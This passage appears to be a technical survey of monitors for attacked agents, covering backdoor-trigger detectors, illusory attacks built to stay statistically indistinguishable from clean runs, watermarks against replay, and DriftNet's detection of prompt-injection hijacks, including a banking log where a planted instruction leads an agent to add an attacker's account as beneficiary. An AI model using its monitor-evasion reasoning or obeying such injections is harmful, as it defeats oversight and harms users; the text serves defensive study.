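BehaviorGuard also replaces suspicious actions crudely, using the most common action at the same time step in clean runs regardless of what the agent currently observes. This can work when runs unfold in nearly the same way, but the lander starts each flight with a different push, so it would need different actions at the same step.

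Yu and colleagues also found that backdoored policies behave slightly differently from clean ones even when no trigger is present. Their scores varied more than those of clean policies in Breakout, but less in a sumo game between two simulated robots. A defender therefore has to know which kind of change to expect in each environment.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) scores each step from the observation and the action together, so in principle it can flag an action that is common in general but unusual for the current observation. The score is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction.

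### How much each input contributed

An agent can take the same action for different reasons. A drone may turn right because there is a column on its left, or because an attacker has altered scattered pixels that mean nothing to a human. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) tries to detect such differences in a simulated drone. The drone's policy receives depth images and the direction and distance to the goal, and sets forward speed and rate of turn.

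They measured each input's contribution with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. For example, a policy might turn at 0 degrees per second with no information, 20 with only the image, −10 with only the direction of the goal, and 14 with both. The image contributes 20 if added first and 24 if added second, so its Shapley value is 22. The direction contributes −10 if added first and −6 if added second, so its value is −8. The two values add up to 14, the turn rate with both inputs.

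Thousands of pixels produce too many combinations to compute, so SHAP approximates these values. The version Hickling and colleagues used compares the network's activity on the current input with its activity on a set of reference inputs.

Their first detector is a network that takes images of every pixel's SHAP values as input. On a clean image, the largest values tend to follow the edges of obstacles, and the researchers expected an attack to shift importance towards the perturbed pixels. The detector correctly classified 80 percent of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked inputs. It was far too slow to use in flight because computing the SHAP values took about 13 seconds per step.

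The second detector uses only 48 SHAP values, taken from a layer inside the policy network, and examines them over ten steps with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. This design cut the time to compute the values to 0.019 seconds and raised accuracy to about 90 percent. If its errors fell equally on clean and attacked steps, it would still raise a false alarm at about one clean step in ten, and the proposed response to an alarm is to stop the drone.

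Hickling and colleagues trained both detectors on labelled examples of attacks, 15,000 of them for the LSTM. They tested the detectors on a single attack method, which perturbs the depth image in 20 small rounds, and the attacker did not try to fool the detectors. The results therefore do not show how well the detectors would recognise a different attack.

The attack's effect on the drone is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers had switched off an obstacle-avoidance aid for the attacked flights. Completed flights fell from 97 to 35 percent, but a drone without the aid completed only 80 percent of flights even when nobody attacked it.

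It remains unclear whether importance patterns add anything to action statistics, because no study appears to have run both kinds of detector on the same policy and attacks. Hickling and colleagues caution against comparing published detection rates, because their own detectors judge single moments and their evaluation counts every attack, whereas AD3 judges a whole game and the visual foresight study left out unsuccessful attacks.

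Another reason for doubt is that the SHAP values of all the inputs add up to the action itself, apart from a constant. Unusual SHAP values may therefore partly reflect an unusual turn, which a monitor could detect directly from the actions with almost no computation. A fair test would train the same LSTM on the last ten actions, and also on the 48 internal signals from which the SHAP values come. Hickling and colleagues report neither comparison.

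Importance patterns would be most valuable if they revealed an attack before it changed the agent's action. They plausibly could, but the drone study offers little evidence that they do. Only about 61 percent of the attacks substantially changed the rate of turn, and Hickling and colleagues suspect that their first detector missed attacks that changed it little or not at all. The LSTM did better, but they do not report how many of those attacks it caught.

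### Activity inside the policy network

A monitor with access to the policy network can also read its activations, the numbers its neurons produce for each input, without working out what each one contributed. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, used activations to find triggers that look like a natural part of the environment. Researchers have since looked for similar signals in the hidden states of language models.

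Vyas and colleagues first showed why such triggers are a problem for an earlier defence, which cleans each observation by removing anything that does not fit the patterns in clean data. In Breakout, the defence removed a white square from the corner of the screen but left a trigger consisting of one missing tile in the wall. Missing tiles are common in Breakout, although the game's rules make this particular gap practically impossible.

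The main test used a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The backdoored agent succeeded in about 95 percent of clean episodes, the same as a normal agent, but it walked into the lava when a few lava squares formed a cross.

The detector records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, such as the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then counts the activations outside these ranges and flags an episode if there are too many. The best version flagged 92 percent of episodes with the trigger and 3 percent of those without. Setting the ranges requires no examples of triggers, and the detector uses very little computation.

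However, the 92 percent comes from the best of nine sets of ranges, each with 80 possible thresholds, and Vyas and colleagues identified the best one using episodes with the trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger can choose settings only by their false-positive rate. The test also involved only one backdoored policy and one type of trigger. The cross is a rare arrangement, so it might also cause unusual activations in a normal agent, but the paper does not report whether it does. If it does, the detector is responding to rare scenes in general and would also flag harmless ones.

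*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The researchers trained opponents to beat simulated robots in two-player games, including one where a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker won 86 percent of the time by lying on the ground in contorted positions, while a normal blocker won 47 percent. When the researchers replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value, the runner won 99 percent of the time, which shows that the blocker had won by disrupting the runner's policy through its observations rather than by obstructing the runner. Nobody had falsified those observations, since the blocker really was in those positions.

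Gleave and colleagues then modelled the activations that the victim's network produced against a normal opponent, and measured how likely other activations were under that model. The adversarial opponents caused the least likely activations, which suggests that a monitor could recognise them. But an opponent that moved at random, and almost never won in most of the games, caused activations almost as unlikely. In a sumo game, even some normal opponents caused activations as unlikely as the random one did. A monitor sensitive enough to catch the adversarial opponents would therefore also flag strange but harmless ones.

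### Searching for triggers by planning

A defender can also look for a trigger before an attacker uses it. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play board games. The defender needs a simulator and must be able to run the agent, but does not need access to its neural network.

The search builds a tree of possible opponent moves. It simulates how the agent responds to each sequence and scores the sequence by how badly the agent does. It then focuses on variations of the most damaging sequences, while still trying some new ones at random. If a sequence reliably causes the failure when replayed, the method records it as a trigger.

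The table shows how often, across 500 attempts, the search found at least one trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second agent to provoke failures. The first two rows cover races between simulated robots, and the others cover a simulated mobile phone network.

| Backdoored agent | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
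| Two-legged robot | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Network, backdoor activates easily | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Network, backdoor rarely activates | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

Once the agent is in use, the monitor checks whether an opponent's move is close to a known trigger. If so, it simulates several alternative actions and chooses the one with the best expected result. For the two-legged robot, this raised the win rate under attack from 35 to 53 percent, above the 47 percent of an agent without a backdoor. For the four-legged robot, the win rate was 31 percent, compared with 40 percent with PolicyCleanse. Each such decision takes about 2,000 simulated steps for the robots, and the monitor does not protect against triggers the search missed.

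Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in agents without backdoors, which suggests few false alarms but may partly reflect its limited search. In very similar games, Gleave and colleagues trained each adversarial opponent for 20 million steps and found behaviour that reliably defeated ordinary agents. A longer search by Plan2Cleanse might therefore also find damaging sequences in agents that nobody has tampered with. The defender would still want to know about these sequences, but they would not be evidence of a backdoor.

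## Attacks that imitate normal trajectories, and the statistical limit on detecting them

The detectors described so far depend on the attacker being careless. For example, an attacker who perturbs each observation separately leaves inconsistencies between consecutive observations. A better-informed attacker can invent a sequence of observations that are consistent with each other and with the agent's actions. There is a statistical limit to how well any monitor can recognise such a sequence.

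### A choice between two distributions

The lander's clean flights differ from one another because each begins with a different push. Some trajectories are common and others are rare, so clean flights have a probability distribution. Attacked flights have another. A monitor that has recorded a trajectory τ must decide which distribution it came from, and the likelihood ratio measures the evidence:

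Λ(τ) = P(τ under attack) / P(τ in a clean run)

A likelihood ratio of 20 means an attacked run is 20 times as likely as a clean run to produce the trajectory. The likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same false-positive rate has a higher recall. Their result applies to every monitor that uses the same trajectory, from a simple rule to a large neural network. Real monitors usually do worse, because their designers have to estimate the distribution of clean trajectories from data and rarely know the distribution of attacked ones.

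Here the KL divergence is the average of ln Λ(τ) over attacked trajectories. When it is zero, Λ(τ) is 1 for every trajectory, so a monitor that flags 5 percent of clean runs will also flag 5 percent of attacked runs. Recall therefore equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5.

When the KL divergence between clean and attacked runs is small, a monitor can do only slightly better than guessing. By Pinsker's inequality, its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most √(KL/2). If the divergence for a whole run is 0.02, a monitor that flags 5 percent of clean runs can catch at most 15 percent of attacked ones.

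### How quickly evidence accumulates

The CUSUM rule adds up evidence best when its score at each step is the logarithm of that step's likelihood ratio. Once an attack begins, the running total then grows at each step by the KL divergence per step, on average. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, set the alarm threshold at the logarithm of the average number of steps between false alarms. Dividing the threshold by the growth per step gives the approximate delay:

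delay ≈ ln(average steps between false alarms) / KL divergence per step

The table gives the delay in steps for two rates of false alarms.

| KL divergence per step | One false alarm per 10,000 steps | One false alarm per 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | 138 |
| 0.01 | 921 | 1,382 |
| 0.001 | 9,210 | 13,816 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only half, but an attack with a tenth of the divergence takes ten times as long to detect. At a divergence of 0.01, the alarm would usually come after a 500-step flight had ended.

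The rule becomes accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and it assumes that the monitor knows both distributions. Salimi, Dey and Ahlén (2018) point out in *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* that CUSUM minimises the average delay for a given time between false alarms, so a cleverer way of adding up the same evidence would not shorten that delay.

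### Illusory attacks

In *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (2022), Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker can do while keeping the divergence between clean and attacked trajectories below a chosen value ε. They later called attacks that meet this constraint ε-illusory attacks. In a perfect illusory attack, the divergence is zero.

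Their divergence is the reverse of the one in the delay rule, averaging over clean trajectories instead of attacked ones. The two versions are zero in the same cases but can otherwise differ greatly. Suppose a sensor always gives the same reading in clean conditions, and an attacker makes it show an impossible value at one step in a hundred. Averaged over clean data, the divergence is only 0.01 per step, which in the delay rule would suggest 921 steps. Averaged over attacked data, it is infinite, because a single impossible value proves the attack, and the first appears after 100 steps on average. A small ε therefore does not guarantee a long delay.

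The paper's simplest example is a one-step game. The game is in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3, and each state has its own correct action. The paper's returns are consistent with the correct action earning 2 points in A and half a point in B, and a wrong action earning nothing. Without an attack, the agent averages 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 point.

An attacker who always swaps the two observations makes every action wrong, so the agent earns nothing. But the agent now observes A in two thirds of games instead of one third. The divergence is 0.23 per game. With one false alarm per 10,000 games, the delay rule gives a detection delay of about 40 games.

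The perfect illusory attack keeps the observed shares of A and B at their normal values by always showing B when the state is A and showing A in half of the games in which the state is B.

| True state | Observation | Probability | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent still observes A in one third of games and B in two thirds, so it cannot detect the attack from its observations. It earns 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of a point on average. To remain undetectable, the attacker has to let the agent earn that sixth of a point more than it would under the simple swap.

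In a longer task, the attacker needs a false starting point that is as likely as the true one. In CartPole, the attacker can report that the pole leans left when it leans right by the same amount. From then on, the attacker simulates how the imaginary pole would respond to each of the agent's actions and reports the result. The agent balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls over. Each false observation follows from the previous one by the true laws of motion, so PEDM's prediction errors look normal.

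Franzmeyer and colleagues tested both kinds of illusory attack on CartPole, Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The monitor was PEDM with a CUSUM alarm, set to flag 3 percent of clean episodes. They compared these attacks with an older one in which a trained adversary chooses damaging perturbations without trying to keep them consistent. The table shows the share of attacked episodes that the monitor flagged, followed by the agent's reward.

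| Task | Reward without attack | Older attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| Pendulum | −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The older attack and the ε-illusory attack in the table could change each reading by up to 0.2 on a normalised scale. When changes were limited to 0.05, the monitor still flagged 76 to 100 percent of episodes with the older attack.

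The monitor flagged perfect illusory attacks about as often as clean episodes, as the theory predicts. But these attacks were not always very harmful, and the agent in Hopper, for example, kept 71 percent of its normal reward.

The results for ε-illusory attacks are weaker evidence about the statistical limit. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to the sensitivity of this detector, and the attack keeps the distance between each false observation and the predicted one small, which is nearly the quantity PEDM measures. The simulators' dynamics are also deterministic, so a monitor with an exact copy could in principle flag any deviation larger than a rounding error. In HalfCheetah, the monitor flagged 3.1 percent of clean episodes but no attacked ones, so the false readings may have been more predictable than real ones. A test for unusually low anomaly scores might have caught some of these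 attacks.

Ten graduate students also judged short videos of CartPole and Pendulum. After watching an introductory video of the normal system, they marked each of 42 clips as showing the same system or a different one. They marked as different 34 percent of the clean clips, 32 percent of the ε-illusory ones, and more than 80 percent of those with older attacks. This is weak evidence that people would miss an illusory attack in practice, because the CartPole clips lasted only 10 frames and the students were unreliable even on clean clips.

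Illusory attacks also require an attacker who knows the transition dynamics well enough to simulate them and controls the entire observation channel. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot in which an attacker can manipulate the cameras but not the internal accelerometers. The accelerometers would then provide what Franzmeyer and colleagues call realism feedback, and an imaginary trajectory would have to agree with their readings.

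### False images that look real

Simulating a few sensor readings is much easier than simulating camera images. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks do not scale to images. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network common in image generation, to produce frames that look like ordinary views of the environment but show a situation different from the real one.

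One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the true scene and changes something that matters to the agent's decision, such as removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk. The other, SHIFT-I, maintains an imaginary scene from frame to frame, such as one where the car has already passed the crosswalk.

SHIFT can steer the agent only at important steps, where the best action is worth much more than the worst. In the following tests, it steered the agent at no more than a quarter of the steps. At the other steps, SHIFT-O passes on the true frame, but SHIFT-I still has to generate false frames to keep its imaginary scene consistent. The table shows the agent's score with and without a defence that reconstructs the true frames using its own diffusion model.

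| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | SHIFT-O, defended | SHIFT-I, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −9.8 | −20.2 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 6.2 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −326.0 | 65.4 | −256.2 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 22.8 | 9.4 |

A few well-timed changes were enough to ruin a game of Pong. In Freeway and Doom, SHIFT-O did much less harm, especially against the defended agent.

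Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of detector on SHIFT. One kind measures how much each frame differs from the previous one and raises an alarm when the differences are unusually large, either for three steps in a row or in a cumulative sum (CUSUM). In Freeway, neither alarm detected SHIFT, even when the attack steered the agent at every step. The alarms also missed several older attacks, including one that rotates the whole image by one degree, so they were not very sensitive. They do not use the agent's actions, and Sun and colleagues report no false-positive rates for them.

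The other detector, DIRE, detects images generated by a diffusion model. It flagged 95 to 98 percent of ordinary generated frames in Pong and Freeway but only 3 to 5 percent of SHIFT's. Sun and colleagues suspect that steering the agent pushes the frames away from the generator's typical output. They trained the classifier on clean frames and ordinary generated ones, so a version trained on SHIFT's frames might detect more of them.

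Each version of SHIFT has a weakness that follows from its design. SHIFT-O makes a pedestrian vanish from one frame to the next, which conflicts with the earlier frames. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its imaginary scene drifts so far from the real one that a single true frame could expose the attack.

### A secret signal in the actions

An attacker can replay recorded sensor readings, as Stuxnet did, without a model of the system. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) considers a plant in a steady state, where the readings fluctuate around fixed values. Recorded readings then have the same statistics as live ones, so for many systems a standard monitor cannot tell them apart after a short transition.

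The defence is to add a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to each action. A heater, for example, might run slightly above its intended power at one step and slightly below it at the next. The live temperature responds to these changes, but a recording contains the response to an earlier signal. Since the monitor knows the current signal, it can calculate how the readings should respond and check whether they do.

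Let r be the variance that the watermark causes in the readings, divided by the variance from all other sources. For a single sensor, the formula that Liu and colleagues give for the average divergence between replayed and live readings becomes

KL = r − ½ ln(1 + r)

Combining this with the delay rule gives the following estimates at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 steps. They are rough because the rule treats the steps as independent, while a watermark's effect can last for several steps.

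| Relative variance r | KL divergence per step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no watermark) | 0 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1,833 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 176 |
| 1 | 0.653 | 14 |

The watermark also disturbs the plant, and the loss in control quality is proportional to the watermark's variance. For a weak watermark, halving the detection delay therefore doubles the loss. Naha and colleagues found that replay attacks on a simulated system of four water tanks were hard to detect with a weak watermark.

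A good design can reduce the loss from watermarking. With several actuators, the most efficient watermark varies them together in the fixed combination that most affects the readings for a given loss. If the plant takes several steps to respond, Naha and colleagues compare each reading with the random signal from that many steps earlier.

Salimi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the plant, the controller and the statistics of the watermark, so only the watermark's random values have to stay secret. Their defence also requires that the false readings do not depend on the watermark, which is a serious limitation. If an attacker intercepts the live readings and adds a constant error, the response to the watermark passes through unchanged. The CartPole attacker would also escape detection if it observed each action, including the random part, as the agent carried it out, because the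 imaginary pole would then respond correctly.

### Comparing the attacker's knowledge with the agent's

Some attackers have only an approximate model of the system, learned by watching it, rather than a recording or a perfect simulation. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies when an agent without a model of its own can detect such an attacker.

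Their agent has learned only Q-values. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for less, because each further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the Q-values are accurate, they satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r now stands for the reward at this step, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the value of the best action there. Rani and Franceschetti's method, Bellman Deviation Detection, calculates the difference at every step:

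d = Q(s, a) − r − γ V(s′)

It then averages d separately for each combination of state and action. Good and bad luck cancel out over many visits, so the averages should settle near zero. If the attacker's model produces some next states too often, the averages move away from zero.

The agent's Q-values also contain errors. If no Q-value is wrong by more than δ, the averages in clean conditions stay within (1 + γ)δ, which serves as the alarm threshold. An attack shifts each average by the attacker's model error, measured in value. This is the difference between the true average of r + γV(s′) and the average that the attacker's model produces. To guarantee detection without false alarms, the smallest shift over all states and actions, Φ, must satisfy

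Φ > 2(1 + γ)δ

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information-advantage condition. The factor of 2 is needed because the agent's own errors can hide up to (1 + γ)δ of the shift, and the remainder must still exceed the threshold.

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.19 and the shift must exceed 0.38. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 points with probability 0.7, and otherwise to a state worth 4. The next state is then worth 8.2 points on average. If the probability in the attacker's model is 0.6, the average falls to 7.6 and the shift is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which exceeds 0.38. If the probability is 0.65, the shift is only 0.27 and the guarantee does not apply.

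The condition is strict because it must hold for every combination of state and action. If the attacker's model is exactly right for one combination, or if the possible next states for that combination are equally valuable, Φ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The monitor may still detect the attack through another combination, since it raises an alarm when any average exceeds the threshold.

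If an attacker attacks intermittently, for a share ν of the time, the shift shrinks from Φ to νΦ. A shift of 0.54 is then enough for detection only when the attack is active more than about 70 percent of the time. Intermittent attacks may achieve less, however. Salimi and colleagues note that isolated false readings can escape detection in the linear systems they study, but that the effect of these readings on the plant fades exponentially.

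The attacker and the agent both learn from data, and Rani and Franceschetti prove that the agent's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's, whichever detector the agent uses. Bellman Deviation Detection achieves this proportional growth, but with a factor of (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. Their simulation, a random walk over 11 positions, confirmed the proportional relationship at γ = 0.4. At γ = 0.99, a common value in reinforcement learning, the factor is more than 400,000 times larger than at 0.4. The detection guarantee holds only as the number of observed steps goes to infinity, so it does not limit how long detection can take.

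### Why new information helps when a better classifier cannot

A classifier's output is computed from the trajectory, so by the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between its output distributions on clean and attacked runs cannot exceed the divergence between the trajectory distributions. Even the likelihood-ratio test does no better than chance against a perfect illusory attack. Better classifiers are still useful when the imitation is imperfect, because they can come closer to that test's performance.

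With private randomness, the monitor has the secret random values as well as the trajectory. A replay breaks the connection between the two, even if the trajectory alone looks normal. Some tests for hijacked language models use a secret key for the same reason. Attackers can use randomness too. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) shows that randomly falsifying the dynamics during training can leave an agent with little information about the true dynamics, even if the agent knows the attacker's strategy.

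An independent sensor also adds information, even if it is not very accurate. Suppose the agent in the one-step game has a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach and that identifies the true state nine times in ten. It agrees with the main observation 90 percent of the time in clean games, but only 37 percent under the perfect illusory attack. The divergence rises from zero to 0.93 per game, and the delay rule gives an alarm after about ten games. If the second sensor sent its readings over the same compromised channel, the attacker could falsify both to agree, and the divergence would return to zero.

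## Detecting hijacked sequences of tool calls

A monitor for an assistant that reads email and makes payments has no laws of motion to rely on. It has to judge whether each tool call still serves the user, which is a vaguer criterion. Several recent detectors try to do this using only the agent's log, which lists the tools the agent called, the arguments it passed and the results it received, often along with its written reasoning. These detectors need no access to the language model's internals, so they also work with models that run on a provider's servers. They don't have to control the agent either, unlike MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's task.

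### The shape of a successful injection

The log of a hijacked agent typically begins with normal steps. The agent then reads a planted instruction through a read-only tool, such as an inbox search. Some of its later actions serve the attacker, doing damage through a tool that changes something, such as a money transfer.

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) turns this pattern into a dataset of 12,536 runs, all written by the language model Llama 3.3 70B rather than carried out by an agent. For each run, the model received a task and a fictional user with three or four contacts. It then wrote the whole log, including the agent's reasoning, the tool calls, the results and a label for every step. The tasks cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records.

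The table shows a typical sequence of labels for each kind of run. N is a normal step, I is an injection that the agent goes on to obey, H is a hijacked step, and R is an injection that the agent resists.

| Kind of run | Runs | Typical labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 3,136 | N N I H H H |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | N I H N N |
| Delayed hijack | 900 | N I N H N |
| Resisted attack | 1,500 | N R N N N |
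| Harmless lookalike | 1,500 | N N N N N |
| Ordinary clean run | 4,000 | N N N N N |

In a partial hijack, the agent obeys the attacker for one or two steps, then notices the mistake and returns to the user's task. In a delayed hijack, the agent continues the user's task and later takes a single action for the attacker. A lookalike contains only legitimate content that resembles an attack, such as a colleague's request to forward a report to the company's own audit address. A detector that relies on suspicious wording alone would flag both the lookalikes and the attacks the agent resisted.

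Pinjari and Saint-Germain told the model which pattern to write. The dataset therefore cannot show how often real attacks follow these patterns.

### How DriftNet judges a run

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) used these labels to train a small neural network that evaluates a finished log. DriftNet first joins each step's tool name, reasoning, arguments and result into one text. A ready-made encoder then turns that text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

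DriftNet adds four numbers that describe the tool call's arguments: whether they contain an email address, whether they contain one outside the user's known contacts, roughly how many such addresses they contain, and whether they contain an outside web address.

A Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then combines the steps. In each of its three layers, it updates the representation of step t with a weighted mixture of information from every step in the run:

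mixture for step t = Σⱼ wₜⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information the network extracts from step j, and the weights wₜⱼ add up to 1. The network computes the weights from the steps themselves, so the representation of a payment can draw heavily on the email that prompted it, even if several steps come between them.

The network averages the final representations to estimate the probability that an attacker hijacked the run, and it raises an alarm when that probability is at least 0.5. It also assigns one of the four labels to each step, so an operator can see which actions to reverse and which source to distrust. The trained part of DriftNet has fewer than two million parameters, while some language models trained for similar work have billions.

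In one banking run, a user asks to apply for a $10,000 loan and to check the fees.

| Step | Tool call | Result | Outside address in arguments | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check credit score | 750, eligible | No | Normal |
| 2 | Get balance | $5,000 | No | Normal |
| 3 | Get loan fees | $500, plus a planted instruction | No | Injection |
| 4 | Add beneficiary | Added successfully | Yes | Hijacked |

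The planted instruction claims that bank policy requires every applicant to send sensitive information to an address at usbank-external.com. All the user's contacts have addresses at usbank.com. The simulated bank has no tool for sending messages, so the agent cannot follow the instruction literally. Instead, it reasons that there is a security requirement and adds "Security Audit" at the planted address as a beneficiary of the account. No money has moved yet, but adding the beneficiary is a step toward a transfer to the attacker.

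At step 3 the four numbers are all zero because the agent's own request was harmless. At step 4 they become 1, 1, 0.33 and 0. This run comes from the training data, so it illustrates the input DriftNet receives but is not evidence that DriftNet works on new cases.

DriftNet's input does not include the user's request, so the network can infer the task only from the agent's reasoning and tool calls. This is easy in the banking run, because the agent writes at step 3 that it needs to check the loan fees. It would be harder if the agent's log contained no reasoning, or if the reasoning already reflected the attacker's version of the task.

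### Results on artificial runs

The test used 1,722 runs with tasks that did not appear in training. DriftNet flagged 763 of the 775 hijacked runs and 14 of the 947 others. This gives an F1 of 0.983. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 98.7 percent of the hijacked runs, DriftNet also identified the exact step where the injection entered. In 97.0 percent it marked exactly the right steps as hijacked.

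For comparison, Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on six counts and flags, such as the number of steps, outside recipients and suspicious words. The table gives the share of runs that each detector flagged.

| Kind of run | Runs | Simple classifier | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Partial hijack | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Delayed hijack | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |
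| Resisted attack | 218 | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless lookalike | 204 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary clean run | 525 | 9.0% | 1.5% |

The simple classifier catches most full hijacks because the evidence accumulates over several steps. It misses most hijacks that have only one or two bad actions among normal ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute DriftNet's advantage to its ability to read the steps as a sequence, but DriftNet also receives embeddings that capture the meaning of the full text, while the simple classifier receives only six numbers. The study does not include a classifier that averages the same embeddings, which would separate the effect of step order from the effect of the richer input.

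Lowering the alarm threshold would not catch the missed attacks, since DriftNet gave 11 of the 12 a probability below 0.12. In nine of the 12, the step that supposedly contained the injection had no recognisable instruction. These misses may therefore come from errors in the dataset more than failures of the detector.

### Shortcuts in the data

The high scores may partly reflect regularities that real logs would not have. The best-documented one is that most of the fictional users in four of the five domains appear in only one kind of run, because of the way the generating jobs ran. A lookup table that predicts each user's usual category from the training data is right about 86 percent of the time on whether a run was hijacked, without using any information about behaviour. DriftNet's four extra numbers do not reveal who the user is, but the text of the steps might, since it can contain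 names, companies and addresses.

In the fifth domain, email, runs of every kind share the same 47 sets of users and contacts, and the lookup table is right only 48 percent of the time. DriftNet still reached an F1 of 0.990 on the email runs, so memorised identities cannot explain its overall score.

The exact step where the injection enters is also fairly easy to predict. In 91 percent of full hijacks the injection comes at step 3, and in nearly all partial and delayed hijacks it comes at step 2. Someone who knew only which of the three patterns a run followed could therefore name the right step about 95 percent of the time, compared with DriftNet's 98.7 percent. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that the identity shortcut cannot explain DriftNet's success at locating the injection. But if a user appears in only one kind of run, a model can infer the pattern from the user's identity, and then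 usually infer the step from the pattern.

The agent's written reasoning may provide the strongest clue. The instructions for generating resisted attacks required the agent to give a specific reason for refusing. These explanations average 54 words, compared with about a dozen for typical reasoning in the dataset. This difference could explain DriftNet's perfect record on resisted attacks.

In partial hijacks, when the agent returned to the user's task, it had to state what had gone wrong. DriftNet reads the whole log before it labels any step, so it can use this later statement to identify the earlier hijacked action. Its 98.6 percent recall on partial hijacks may depend on such statements. Testing it on logs with the reasoning removed would show how much, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain do not report such a test.

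The runs are also short, with 3 to 11 steps, so even in a delayed hijack the attacker's action comes only a few steps after the injection. An agent that works for hours could act on an injected instruction hundreds of steps later. One model wrote all the runs, so the results do not show how DriftNet would perform on logs from other models or from real agents.

### When the attacker uses a known contact

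Some attacks need no outside address. An injected instruction might tell the agent to send a confidential salary list to everyone in the office, delete a folder, or pay a regular supplier twice. DriftNet's outside-recipient numbers stay at zero in all these cases.

About 33 percent of the hijacked runs in AgentDrift contain neither an outside recipient nor an outside web address. If the share is similar in the test set, about 250 of its hijacked runs lack both. DriftNet missed only 12 hijacked runs in total, so it would have caught at least 95 percent of those 250. It can therefore detect hijacking without an outside recipient or address, at least on this dataset, where the planted instruction is usually legible and the agent often explains why it is obeying. Still, 11 of the 12 misses involved only internal actions, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder.

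AgentDrift counts an email address as outside only if its domain differs from those of the user and all the user's contacts. If one contact uses a public email service, an attacker's address at the same service counts as known. The four numbers don't depend on the recipient's bank account number, so they are the same whether a transfer goes to an attacker's account or to the user's landlord.

The hardest case is the bill on which an attacker has changed only the account number, because the logged actions still follow the original task. A monitor needs a trusted record of the supplier's real account number to catch this. AgentDrift has a category for attacks that corrupt the arguments of a correct tool call, and DriftNet caught 98.7 percent of them. But the model that generated the attacks often produced ordinary data theft instead, and 54 percent of the runs in this category include a message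 or other action directed at an outside address. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well DriftNet detects attacks that change a single argument.

### Learning from normal runs

DriftNet needs labelled examples of attacks. Other detectors learn what normal sequences look like, much as PEDM learns the lander's normal dynamics.

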